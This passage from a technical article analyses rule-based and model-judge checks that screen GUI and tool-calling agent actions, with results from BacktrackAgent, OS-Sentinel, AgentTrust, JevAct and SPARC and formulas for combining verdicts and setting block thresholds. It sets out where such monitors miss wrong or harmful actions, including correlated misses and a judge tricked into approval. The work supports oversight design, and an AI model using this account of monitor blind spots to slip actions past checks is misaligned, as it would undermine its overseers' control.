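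4. The **judger**, a trained judge, answers yes or no to whether the action helps complete the task. It receives the same information as the generator, plus the proposed action and the next page.
5. If either check fails, the **reflector** proposes another action. It receives all the failed attempts at this step and the page that the latest one led to. The new action goes through the same checks, and the agent can try up to three replacements.

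In the paper's example, the user wants one large black tea latte with extra vanilla syrup. On the drink's page, the agent clicks the plus button, which changes the order to two cups. The judge rejects this, and the reflector picks the extra-large cup instead. The judge rejects that too, so the reflector scrolls to look for the syrup, and this action passes. The rules alone would have allowed both mistakes, because each click was on the list of available actions and changed the page.

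BacktrackAgent only partly screens actions before they run, because both checks use the page that follows the action. Only the format rule could run on the proposed action alone.

In the main experiments, the second page came from Mobile3M, a dataset covering 49 phone apps, rather than from a live app. To build the dataset, software explored each app, tried every available action on each page and recorded which page each one led to. During the test, the agent could look up the result of an action and go back freely.

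An agent could consult such a map before tapping a real button, so the check would happen before execution. But someone would first have to explore the app, including the page that follows a payment. The map also shows only what happened during that exploration, so the agent can't use it to predict whether a card will work today.

### What each check added

The Mobile3M test set has 2,689 tasks with an average of 4.8 steps. A task counts as a success if the agent reaches the final page of the recorded solution, even by a different route. The table also gives step accuracy, which compares the target's position or text with the recorded action.

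| Checks in use | Task success | Step accuracy, position | Step accuracy, text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 48.46% | 83.22% | 81.72% |
| Rules only | 48.79% | 83.35% | 81.84% |
| Judge only | 53.66% | 84.75% | 83.12% |
| Both | 54.11% | 84.94% | 83.24% |

The rules alone added 0.33 percentage points, or about 9 tasks, and the judge alone added 5.20 points, or about 140 tasks. Together they added 5.65 points. The paper's headline gain of 7.59 points is larger because the paper compares BacktrackAgent with an older agent, ReachAgent, which also differs in other ways.

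A small gain in accuracy per step becomes a larger gain over a whole task. Step accuracy by position rose only 1.72 points when the two checks were added. If errors were independent, this would raise the chance of getting every step right in a task of average length, 4.8 steps, from about 41 to 46 percent. The measured share of tasks with every position right rose by a similar amount, from 38.90 to 43.25 percent.

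Adding the rules to the judge raises the score by 0.45 points, but this gain is uncertain because it is about as large as the difference between training runs. Wu and colleagues trained the whole agent twice more with different random seeds, and it scored 53.70 and 53.85 percent instead of 54.11. The judge's contribution is far too large to be explained by differences between runs.

The rules take almost no time, though. An average step took 1.94 seconds, of which the generator used 1.0 seconds, the judge 0.8, the reflector 0.13 and the rules 0.003. The reflector's average is low because it runs only after a rejection. The checks and retries roughly halved the agent's speed, and a live app would add its own loading time. The rules are so fast that they are worth keeping even if they save only a few tasks in a thousand.

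### Why the rules added so little

The team's explanation is that a good generator rarely proposes an invalid action. Theirs was trained on about 260,000 recorded steps and receives a list of the available actions with every page. It can produce a valid action by copying from that list, so the format rule has few invalid actions to catch.

The checks also played a part in training. After the initial training, the team trained the generator and reflector further with the loss

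L = L(generator) + 0.1 × L(verifier) + 0.1 × L(judger).

The first term measures how poorly the model reproduces the recorded actions. The verifier term is 1 if the rules reject the action and 0 otherwise, and the judger term is the probability the judge assigns to "no". This stage raised the full agent's success rate from 52.18 to 54.11 percent. It may also have taught the generator to avoid some actions the rules would have caught.

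The ablation doesn't support another possible explanation, that the judge catches the same errors as the rules because it can also notice that a page hasn't changed. The rules added 0.33 points without the judge and 0.45 points with it. If the overlap were large, they would have added less with the judge than without it.

Actions that change nothing may also do less damage than other mistakes. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, they account for 68 of the 518 error labels (13 percent) that experts gave to failed desktop runs by 12 agents. When other agents took over after such an error, they still completed the task 42.6 percent of the time. When the first agent had instead worked on the wrong file, cell or slide, they completed it only 12.7 percent of the time. A rule that catches ineffective actions therefore often prevents a mistake that the agent could have fixed without it.

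The rules could matter much more with a different generator. *ROSE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can turn what they see into correct clicks, sorts failed clicks by cause. Malformed or otherwise invalid outputs made up 57 and 55 percent of the failures of two Claude models. GPT-5.5 passed 89.7 percent of the click tests, and few of its failures were invalid outputs. Developers can tell which case applies to them by counting invalid actions in their agent's logs.

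### When a correct action leaves the page unchanged

The page-change rule is meant to catch clicks that miss their target or hit a disabled button. Wu and colleagues expect it to work on phones, desktops and websites. Other systems use similar tests. *ProBench* (2025), for example, gives a model the screens from before and after a click and tells it to answer "Invalid click" if they show no change.

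But some correct actions have little or no visible effect. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a click that places the cursor next to a letter in a document. Only the cursor moves, so a coarse comparison of the screens would miss it. Copying text to the clipboard may not change the screen at all.

*OSExpert* (2026) instructs its judging model to count a click on a button that opens a sidebar as reasonable even if the sidebar is already open and nothing happens. Under the definition from *CUARewardBench*, the click would be redundant rather than wrong, so whether flagging it is a false alarm depends on the definition.

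Slow apps cause a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues, whose model predicts each action's effect, list network and rendering delays among the reasons agents misread what their actions did. If the coffee app takes three seconds to respond and the rule compares the pages after only one, the rule will flag a correct tap. The agent may then tap the plus button again and order an extra cup. The Mobile3M experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the software had stored every page in advance.

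The opposite error occurs when the page changes for an unrelated reason. If a clock on the screen advances by a minute, an exact comparison detects a difference and passes a click that did nothing. Ignoring small differences would fix this but would also hide the moving cursor.

Ma and colleagues address this by identifying what changed before judging whether the action succeeded. Ordinary software compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws boxes around the areas that differ. A model then describes each change and discards unrelated ones, such as a clock update. At this stage the model is told where the agent clicked but not what the agent intended, so that it doesn't report a change just because the agent intended it. The model receives the intention in the final stage, when it decides whether the action succeeded.

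The team had found that a conventional check after execution caused 61 of 223 failed runs by the agent GUI-Owl-32B. In 43 of the 61, the model had misidentified what changed on the screen. The new method raised the average success rate of four models on a set of desktop tasks by 5.94 percentage points, but each task took about 16 percent longer. However, a model decides which changes count, so this is no longer a simple rule.

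### What the checks caught and what they spoiled

Wu and colleagues published the outcomes of both checks together as percentages of all the actions on Mobile3M. Per 10,000 actions, they are:

| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 848 | 281 | 1,129 |
| Let through | 1,098 | 7,773 | 8,871 |
| Total | 1,946 | 8,054 | 10,000 |

The base error rate is 19.5 percent. The checks flagged 1,129 actions, of which 848 were wrong, so precision is about 75 percent (75.12 in the paper). There were 1,946 wrong actions in total, so recall is 43.58 percent. The checks also flagged 281 of the 8,054 right actions, a false block rate of 3.5 percent. One likely reason they miss more than half of the wrong actions is the judge's training data, which contained 259,725 right actions and only 27,463 wrong ones.

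Some of these "wrong" actions are probably acceptable, because the labels, like GAIA's, come from comparing actions with recorded steps. The paper explains its measures with three short example tasks, all of which the agent completes. Only 7 of the 10 steps match the recording by position, and only 6 match by text. In one task, the agent searches for "Black tea Latte" where the recording has "Latte", and both searches lead to the right drink.

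Flagging an error is useful only if the agent then chooses a better action. Of the 848 wrong actions that the checks flagged, the reflector replaced 237 with a right one, and 611 stayed wrong. The checks also flagged 281 right actions, of which 203 stayed right and 78 became wrong. The reflector therefore corrected 2.37% of all actions and spoiled 0.78%, a net gain of 1.59 percentage points. This agrees with the ablation, in which step accuracy rose by 1.72 points when measured by position and 1.52 when measured by text.

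The paper reports that the reflector corrects 38.93 percent of the flagged actions. That figure counts both the 237 wrong actions that the reflector repaired and the 203 correct actions that it left intact, which together make up 440 of the 1,129 flagged actions. The reflector repaired only 28 percent of the flagged errors (237 of 848). The retries raised the share of flagged actions that were correct from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

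It is still useful for the reflector to leave right actions intact, and its training data includes 51,945 right actions for which the correct response is to propose the same action again. But its prompt includes an instruction to produce an action different from all earlier attempts. The training seems to have outweighed this instruction, since 72 percent of the wrongly flagged actions stayed right.

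### Simulated pages and typed text

The results above depend on the judge having the actual next page. For recordings without a map of the app, the team used the marked-up screenshots described in the first section. These show a click as a red box, a scroll as an arrow, and typed text drawn in place. With these simulated pages, the judge has about the same evidence as a judge that decides before execution.

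On Mobile3M, using simulated pages eliminated most of the benefit. Task success was 49.16 percent, 0.70 points above the agent with neither check, while actual pages gave a gain of 5.65 points. Step accuracy fell slightly, by 0.06 points when measured by position and 0.29 when measured by text. The page-change rule probably also stopped working, because the red box makes the new picture different from the old one.

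Simulated pages worked better on Auto-UI, a larger collection of recorded phone tasks. The share of tasks in which every action matched the recording rose from 25.83 percent with the generator alone to 29.72 percent with the full agent. On Mobile3M, it fell from 29.56 to 28.93 percent with simulated pages. The difference may be because the Auto-UI judge was trained on about 11 times as many wrong actions and the generator made more mistakes for it to catch. A judge can therefore help without seeing the next page, but it doesn't always.

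Typed text got slightly worse even with actual pages. The team broke down its results by type of action and compared them with ReachAgent's:

| Type of action | ReachAgent | BacktrackAgent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Click (position) | 82.09% | 83.52% |
| Scroll (position) | 71.25% | 72.40% |
| Text input (position) | 92.80% | 91.20% |
| Text input (text) | 88.80% | 86.80% |
| Declaring the task complete | 91.82% | 95.02% |

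The team gives two reasons for the drop. Typing changes little on the page, so the checks have less evidence to use, and the reflector tends to replace a search term with words from the user's request. If the user asks for today's gold price, "gold price" may be a good search, but a retry could change it to "today's gold price". The published shares imply only about 500 text inputs in the test set, so the drop amounts to roughly 10 actions. Because ReachAgent is a separate agent, showing that the checks caused the drop would require a comparison with BacktrackAgent's own generator.

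### The same checks on a better agent

BacktrackAgent's generator made an error in almost one in five actions. The same checks would be less precise on a more accurate agent, for the reason given in the first section. In the table, only the base error rate changes, while recall stays at 43.58 percent and the false block rate at 3.5 percent. Counts are per 10,000 actions.

| Base error rate | Wrong actions flagged | Right actions flagged | Precision |
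|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 19.5% | 848 | 281 | 75% |
| 5% | 218 | 331 | 40% |
| 2% | 87 | 342 | 20% |

The false block rate would have to fall from 3.5 percent to about 0.3 percent to keep precision at 75 percent at a base error rate of 2 percent.

Auto-UI offers a rough test of this calculation in the other direction. The generator got about 25 percent of Auto-UI's steps wrong. With Mobile3M's recall and false block rate, the formula from the first section predicts a precision of 80 percent, and the measured value was 80.01 percent. The close match is partly luck, because the team trained a separate judge for Auto-UI, and its recall was slightly higher, at 48 percent.

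Low precision would waste time and could also make BacktrackAgent less accurate. The reflector spoils 28 percent of the correct actions it receives and repairs the same share of the wrong ones, so retries lower step accuracy when fewer than half of the flagged actions are actually wrong. With the rates in the table, precision falls to that threshold at a base error rate of about 7 percent. A check that helped this agent could therefore harm a more accurate one unless the judge and reflector also improved.

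In practice, recall and the false block rate would change. A better agent probably makes subtler mistakes, which would lower recall and reduce precision further. A newer judge would raise recall and lower the false block rate. Developers therefore need to measure precision again whenever they change the agent or the judge.

Current agents still make enough mistakes on hard tasks for a judge to be useful. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, 89.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's steps made progress toward the subgoal they were aimed at, compared with 86.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 78.9 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol. The remaining 10 to 21 percent are only a rough guide to the base error rate, because some steps without progress are harmless and the count leaves out steps that weren't aimed at any subgoal. GPT-5.6-Sol also did the grading, and it agreed with human annotators much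 less on progress than on whether a subgoal was complete. Error rates of 2 or 5 percent are more plausible for short, familiar tasks such as ordering a coffee, where most of the same judge's alarms would be false.

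## How to resolve disagreements between a rule and a judge

BacktrackAgent proposes a new action whenever its rules or its judge rejects the current one. This avoids having to choose between the two checks when they disagree, but it also blocks every good action that either one wrongly rejects. Whether this is the best policy depends on how often each check is wrong and how serious the mistakes would be.

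### What each combination of verdicts means

| Rule | Judge | Usual meaning | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Approves | The action is probably right, though both checks may have missed an error | Run it |
| Fails | Approves | The action makes sense but can't run, or the rule used outdated data | Refresh the data and repeat the rule; block if it fails again |
| Passes | Objects | The action can run but may not help, or the judge is mistaken | Weigh the objection against the cost of a mistake |
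| Fails | Objects | The action is almost certainly wrong | Block it |

Suppose the coffee shop has run out of large cups and the app has disabled the "Large" button. The agent proposes to tap it, and the judge approves because the user asked for a large coffee. The judge is right about the user's aim, but the tap can't work, so the rule should block it. *CARE* (2026), a system that screens shell commands, similarly blocks a command without consulting its judge when the rule evidence is strong enough.

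The exception is a rule check that used outdated data, for example because the shop restocked after the last lookup. The system should then look up the state again, which is usually quick, rather than let the judge overrule the result.

Bugs in how a rule reads its data can cause many false alarms. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which uses Claude Opus 4.6 to turn an airline's policy into code that checks bookings and cancellations before they go through. The first version of the code flagged 11.3 percent of correct calls. Its bugs included reading an error message as a customer record and using reservation data that a later lookup had replaced. One round of repairs cut that rate to 1.4 percent.

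When an action passes the rule but the judge flags it, the flag is only an estimate, and it can be a poor one. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow policies, a model judge reported violations in 159 of 207 cases. Its agreement with human annotators was close to chance, although the annotators disagreed with each other only once. A flag from a judge this unreliable gives a developer almost no reason to block an action.

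A check can also crash or time out and return no verdict. The rules in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let the call through if their code fails, so that bugs don't block valid calls. *AgentTrust* (2026), which checks commands and file operations for safety, instead marks the action for review. Letting the action through is reasonable for a click that the agent can undo, but not for a payment.

### Blocking on either objection or only on both

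Two simple ways to combine the verdicts are to block an action if either check objects, or to block it only if both do. Let the rule have recall R₁ and false block rate F₁, and let the judge have R₂ and F₂. The simplest formulas for the combined rates assume conditional independence, which means that among wrong actions, a flag from the rule makes a flag from the judge neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among good actions.

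If one objection is enough to block, a wrong action gets through only when both checks miss it. The chance of that is (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂). A good action gets through only when both checks approve it. Therefore:

recall = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)

false block rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

If blocking takes two objections, both checks have to flag the action:

recall = R₁R₂

false block rate = F₁F₂

The following example uses invented numbers. The rule has a recall of 20 percent and a false block rate of 0.5 percent, while the judge's rates are 60 percent and 4 percent. The agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1,000 are wrong.

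| Policy | Recall | False block rate | Wrong actions blocked | Good actions blocked | Precision | Wrong share of actions that run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule alone | 20% | 0.5% | 200 | 45 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| Judge alone | 60% | 4% | 600 | 360 | 62.5% | 4.4% |
| Either objects | 68% | 4.48% | 680 | 403 | 62.8% | 3.6% |
| Both object | 12% | 0.02% | 120 | 2 | 98.5% | 8.9% |

The "either" policy, which blocks an action if the rule or the judge objects, stops 80 more wrong actions than the judge alone, but also 43 more good ones. Requiring both to object almost eliminates false blocks, but it lets through 880 of the 1,000 wrong actions, more than either check would alone.

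The "both" policy does badly because the two checks mostly test for different errors. A format rule doesn't flag the order for the extra-large coffee, so the policy always lets it through. Requiring both checks to flag an action makes more sense when they test for the same error, such as a wrong delivery date that a rule reads from the app's data and a judge reads from the screen.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) proves a related result without assuming independence. If a deterministic check and a judge both have to approve, adding the judge can never increase the number of wrong results that get through. The only errors it can add are false rejections. An attacker who tricks the judge into approving also gains nothing, because the deterministic check still has to pass.

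The proof and the formulas cover verdicts on a fixed set of proposals, but a running agent reacts to a block by proposing something else. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, points out that error rates measured on recorded runs may therefore not carry over to a system that blocks actions. Developers still have to measure how many tasks the whole system completes.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

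Conditional independence often fails. If both checks tend to catch the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, combining them adds less than the formulas predict. To allow for this, let c be the share of wrong actions that both checks flag, minus R₁R₂. Let d be the same difference for good actions, using F₁F₂. Then:

| Policy | Recall | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either objects | R₁ + R₂ − R₁R₂ − c | F₁ + F₂ − F₁F₂ − d |
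| Both object | R₁R₂ + c | F₁F₂ + d |

The largest possible c is the smaller of the two recalls minus their product, a limit that *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses for medical tests. In the invented example, this is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. At that limit, the judge catches every error the rule catches, so the "either" policy has a recall of 60 percent. At the smallest possible c, the two checks never catch the same error, and the policy's recall is 80 percent. The false block rate stays between 4.0 and 4.5 percent because the rule blocks few good actions.

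Medical testing shows how errors can overlap. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 9.9 percent of the other patients. If the errors were independent, treating a patient as positive when either test was positive should have raised detection to 99 percent and false alarms to 18.9 percent. The repeat test found no additional cancer, and false alarms rose to 13.6 percent. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but repeating a test doesn't help with a case it consistently misses.

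Adding more model judges can have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors also overlapped between language models and decision models, which return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text.

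A rule and a judge are more likely to make different errors if they use different evidence. If both read an outdated interface tree, they may both accept a click on a button that has already disappeared. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of agreement between an agent and its judge. It also cites a payment check that counted independent sources instead of votes. At the same level of safety, this check blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 percent.

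*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested how much it helps to give judges different evidence. It used model judges to detect harm after an agent had finished. One judge read the record of the agent's actions and its final message, while another inspected the resulting state of the computer. Together they caught 109 of 127 harms. Both judges caught 66 of these, only the judge that inspected the state caught another 33, and only the judge that read the record caught the other 10.

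The overlap between the judges' misses varied by test set. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer-use runs, the two judges caught 39 and 41 of 61 harms. If their errors had been independent, about 7 harms would have escaped both judges, but 14 did. The "either" policy, which counts a harm as caught if at least one judge flags it, therefore had a recall of 77 percent instead of the expected 88 percent.

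Another option is to give one judge all the evidence and let it decide. Setia and colleagues also tried this, and this judge missed more harms than the one that saw only the state. On OS-Harm it made about half as many tool calls (12.6 per run instead of 24.1), so it seems to have relied on the agent's record instead of checking for itself. For the same reason, keeping a rule's verdict separate is probably safer than including it in the judge's prompt and letting the judge decide.

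Developers can measure how much a rule and a judge overlap by running both on the same labeled actions and counting the four combinations of verdicts, separately for wrong and good actions. Counting across all actions isn't enough, because two useful checks should both flag wrong actions more often than good ones, and so agree more often than unrelated checks would. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports that a rule checker and a trained monitor flagged 131 runs in common, close to the 136 expected if their flags were unrelated. The rule checker's flags also had little relation to whether the run failed, so it was probably detecting a different kind of problem.

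### OS-Sentinel

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two policies on 204 recorded phone runs, half of them unsafe. Some of its rules compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the system files' size, owner and modification time, and flag any change from one step to the next. Other rules search the screen for sensitive words and for patterns such as credit card numbers. The judge is a vision-language model that reads the screenshots and actions.

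With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the results were:

| Policy | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Either objects | 70.2% | 73.2% |
| Both object | 52.8% | 66.5% |

F1 has the same weakness here as on OS-Critic Bench, because a check that flagged every run would score 66.7 percent, close to the "either" policy's score and well above the "both" policy's. The published figures imply that the "both" policy caught about 37 percent of the unsafe runs and flagged 4 or 5 percent of the safe ones. It could be the better choice if false alarms cause serious problems.

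The corresponding estimates for the "either" policy are less certain because the paper's tables give slightly different accuracies for it. The policy comparison gives 73.2 percent and the main results give 69.1 percent, with the same F1 score. The higher figure implies that the policy flagged about 17 percent of the safe runs and the lower one about 35 percent, so the small discrepancy makes a large difference to how often the system would interrupt a user.

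The results with GPT-4o show the trade-off more clearly. In one setup, the judge alone and the combined system both had an accuracy of 60.8 percent, but F1 was 56.0 percent for the judge alone and 66.1 percent for the combined system. These figures imply that F1 rose only because the combined system flagged more runs, catching about 27 more unsafe ones and wrongly flagging about 27 more safe ones.

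In one false alarm, the user had asked the agent to clear an app's cache to free up space. The rule detected that files had changed and flagged the step as destructive. Human annotators considered it safe because the user had requested it and the loss was reversible. Under the "either" policy, the rule's flag was enough to block the step.

This case limits the principle that a judge can't overrule a failed rule. A tap on a disabled button will fail, but a change to a file may be harmless. The rule correctly detected the change, and its developers had decided in advance to treat such changes as dangerous. A judge that has the user's request should be able to overrule the inference of danger, but not the finding that the files changed.

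The judge made similar mistakes. It tended to flag any bulk deletion that the user hadn't confirmed, but when an agent deleted a batch of notifications, annotators often tolerated the loss of a few unimportant ones, such as promotions.

OS-Sentinel is only indirect evidence about screening actions before they run. It checks whether actions are safe, not whether they make progress, and its file rule compares the system's state before and after a step, so it can't prevent the change it detects. The rates above are also for whole runs rather than single steps. On a separate test of finding the first unsafe step, the best version scored 31.4 out of 100, while a check that never flagged anything would score 50 by the paper's scoring formula.

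### Combined checks before execution

AgentTrust tests the "either" policy on actions that haven't run yet. It has 170 rules for risky commands, file operations and network requests. If the rules block an action, it stays blocked. Otherwise a judge, DeepSeek-V3, also evaluates it, and the stricter of the two verdicts applies.

| Check | Safe actions flagged, 300-action set | Dangerous actions missed, 300-action set | Safe actions flagged, 630-action set | Dangerous actions missed, 630-action set |
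|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules alone | 2.3% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Judge alone | 7.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Either objects | 9.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The combination raised nearly as many false alarms as the rules and the judge did in total, as the independence formula predicts, and it missed only one dangerous action in each set. However, the developers added rules after seeing what the earlier ones had missed in the larger set, so the rules would probably miss more on new commands.

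Adding the judge lowered overall accuracy on the smaller set from 95 to 88 percent. By the published rates, that is 21 more wrong verdicts. The combination flagged 9 more safe actions but missed 6 fewer dangerous ones, which accounts for a net 3 of those errors. The other 18 were probably actions labeled "warn" that the judge escalated. *AgentTrust* recommends the combination for production data and irreversible operations, and rules alone for interactive developer tools, where each refusal annoys the user.

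JevAct also blocks an action if either check finds a violation, but it requires high confidence from the judge. Any violation the code finds is enough for a flag. The judge, Kev-27B, answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation. A "no" counts only if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 5 percent or less. This limits false alarms from low-confidence answers.

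On 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rates were:

| Checks in use | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| None | 50.0% |
| Judge only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

Here the rules contributed more than the judge, the reverse of BacktrackAgent's result. JevAct's code checks dates, amounts and eligibility against the airline's records, while BacktrackAgent's rules check little more than format and whether the page changed. Each setup ran only once, and the results for code alone and for both checks differ by only two tasks. Flagging every booking or change once, correct or not, left the success rate at 50 percent, so the gain in this test didn't come simply from making the agent try again.

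A call can be wrong even if both checks approve it. JevAct examined 101 incorrect calls, and 42 of them violated none of the requirements in the judge's questions. Those questions came from the airline's policy, and a call can comply with the policy without being what the customer asked for.

### How likely an error must be to justify a block

Sun and colleagues justify the "either" policy on the grounds that a false alarm causes a pause, while a missed error can cause irreversible loss. To make this comparison precise, let p be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, given both verdicts. Let B be the loss from blocking a good action and M the loss from letting a wrong one through, and assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

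Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because it does harm only if the action was good. Running the action has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)B,

which is the same as

p > B / (B + M).

This threshold is a standard result in machine learning, associated with *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false block. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and if a miss costs nine times as much, it is 10 percent. *CASEL* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tool calls by multiplying the estimated probability of failure by the estimated cost of its consequences.

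The invented example gives a value of p for each combination of verdicts. For instance, of the actions that fail the rule but that the judge approves, 80 are wrong and 43 are good, so p is 65 percent. The last column repeats the calculation for an agent that errs only 2 percent of the time.

| Rule | Judge | Chance of error, base error rate 10% | Chance of error, base error rate 2% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
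| Fails | Objects | 98.5% | 92% |
| Fails | Approves | 65% | 25% |
| Passes | Objects | 57% | 20% |
| Passes | Approves | 3.6% | 0.7% |

A rule failure multiplies the odds of an error by 40 here (20 percent divided by 0.5 percent), while the judge's approval divides them by only 2.4, which is far too weak to cancel the failure. The 65 percent figure includes cases in which the rule used outdated data, which is why it may look low for a rule that is supposed to check a fact. If a second lookup reduced the rule's false block rate to 0.05 percent without affecting its recall, the figure would rise to about 95 percent.

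**A reversible click.** Suppose a needless block adds one extra step and a wrong click adds two, one for the click and one to go back. The threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. With a base error rate of 10 percent, the system should block the click if either check flags it. With the better agent, one flag is no longer enough to block it, although a failed executability rule still justifies a second lookup.

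Suppose a wrong payment costs 50 times as much as a needless block. The system should then hold any payment whose chance of being wrong is above a threshold of 1/51, or about 2 percent. With a base error rate of 10 percent, even a payment that both checks approve has a 3.6 percent chance of being wrong, so the system should hold every payment, for example until the user confirms it. With the better agent, it can let a payment through when both checks approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses the same 50-to-1 ratio in its experiments, where escalating everything to a person was also the lowest-cost policy.

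The same rule and judge can therefore need different policies for different actions, and the right policy for each action can change as the agent improves. Developers also have to account for all the effects of a false block, including retries that sometimes replace a right action with a wrong one, as happened with BacktrackAgent.

The threshold works only if p is a realistic probability, and a model's stated confidence often isn't. JevAct acts on a judge's answer only when "yes" has a probability of 5 percent or less. The judge answers a dozen or more questions about each call, and a single mistaken "no" can be enough to flag it, so a strict limit on each answer keeps the total number of false alarms down. Taken literally as a threshold of 95 percent, the limit would imply that a needless block is 19 times as bad as a miss, which is implausible for bookings and cancellations. On 260 labeled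 calls, this setting flagged 32 of 101 wrong calls and 2 of 159 correct ones.

A limit chosen for one judge may also not suit another. On the shorter of those calls, a smaller version of the judge, Kev-9B, caught 8 of 69 wrong calls with the 5 percent limit and 16 with a 10 percent limit, without false alarms at either limit. Developers should therefore choose the limit from labeled actions, using the judge and agent they plan to deploy. Where labels are scarce, they can at least count how often each combination of verdicts is wrong and compare that share with the threshold.

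## Which actions are sent to a judge, and what that costs

A judge takes much longer to run than a rule. In BacktrackAgent, the judge took an average of 0.8 seconds per step, and the rules took 0.003 seconds. An agent can therefore run the rules first, send the actions they can't decide to a fast judge, and send only the actions that judge flags to a slower one.

A rule can reject an action without a judge, as a schema check does when a call names an unknown tool. It can also approve an action without one, for example by letting every scroll run. Approvals usually save many more judge calls, because most agents propose far more harmless actions than malformed ones. They are also riskier, because no judge examines the approved actions.

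### The expected cost per action

Let s be the share of actions that the rules send on to the fast judge, and f the share of those that the fast judge flags. The average cost of screening an action is then

cost = C(rule) + s × C(fast) + s × f × C(slow).

Suppose the rule takes 3 milliseconds and costs nothing, the fast judge takes 0.5 seconds and costs 0.2 cents, and the slow judge takes 5 seconds and costs 1 cent. If the rules settle 60 percent of actions and the fast judge flags a tenth of the rest, then s is 0.4 and f is 0.1:

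time = 0.003 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.403 seconds

money = 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.12 cents

With these invented prices, screening 1,000 actions costs:

| Design | Time | Money |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow judge on every action | 83 minutes | $10.00 |
| Fast judge on every action, slow judge on its flags | 17 minutes | $3.00 |
| Rules, then fast judge, then slow judge | 7 minutes | $1.20 |

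The fast judge is worth adding when C(fast) is less than (1 − f) × C(slow), where f is the fraction of actions it flags. Here it takes at most a fifth of the time and money that the slow judge does, so adding it saves both as long as it flags less than 80 percent of the actions it receives.

The last row is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the fast judge still flags a tenth of the actions it receives, even though the rules have already removed the most harmless ones. If the judge would have flagged none of those, f rises to 0.25, and the totals become 12 minutes and $1.80. The formula also leaves out the time and money spent after a needless block, when the agent has to propose another action and the checks run again.

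The delay also varies widely around the average. In the original example, 60 percent of actions wait 3 milliseconds, 36 percent wait half a second, and 4 percent wait five and a half seconds.

The slow judge can be a person, in which case the last term dominates. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved about 90 percent of a coding agent's actions and sent the rest to a human reviewer over Slack. If each review took two minutes, the average wait would be about 12 seconds per action, though most actions would hardly wait.

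### SPARC: rules that only reject

SPARC (Semantic Pre-execution Analysis for Reliable Calls) checks tool calls before they run. It is part of IBM's open-source Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, which Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026) present in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*. It has three stages:

1. **Syntax.** Rules check the call against the list of tools and the tool's schema.
2. **Meaning.** One or more model judges assess whether the agent chose a suitable tool, whether the conversation supports each value, and whether the agent has skipped a step that the call depends on.
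3. **Format and units.** A model looks for values in the wrong form, such as a date or currency that the tool can't read, and the system converts them.

If SPARC rejects a call, it returns the reason and a suggested correction to the agent. AgentToolkit's *SPARC* documentation includes an example of a call that only the second stage could catch. The user wants to email an address that begins with "team", but the agent's call has "teams". Both are valid text, so the call fits the schema.

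The syntax rules do little to reduce the number of calls the judges review, because a call that passes the rules still goes to the judges. Only about 1 percent of the coding agent's calls in the StateMirror study broke a schema, so s, the share of calls sent to the judges, would be about 99 percent even if every schema failure ended the review.

Developers control the cost mainly by choosing a track in advance. The syntax track runs only the rules. The fast track adds two general questions for a judge, and the slow track adds further questions and the unit checks. AgentToolkit recommends the syntax track for tools with no parameters or only simple ones. That advice is doubtful, because the coffee shop's `add_to_cart` tool has only simple parameters, yet the syntax track would pass the order for an extra-large cup.

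On 1,500 requests, each paired with a right and a wrong call, SPARC's fast track was correct 88.1 percent of the time with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge and took 2.5 seconds per call. Two small models that return only a score were correct 73 and 75 percent of the time and took 12 and 25 milliseconds per call. For a task with 20 tool calls, the checks would therefore take about 50 seconds with SPARC's fast track and half a second or less with either small model.

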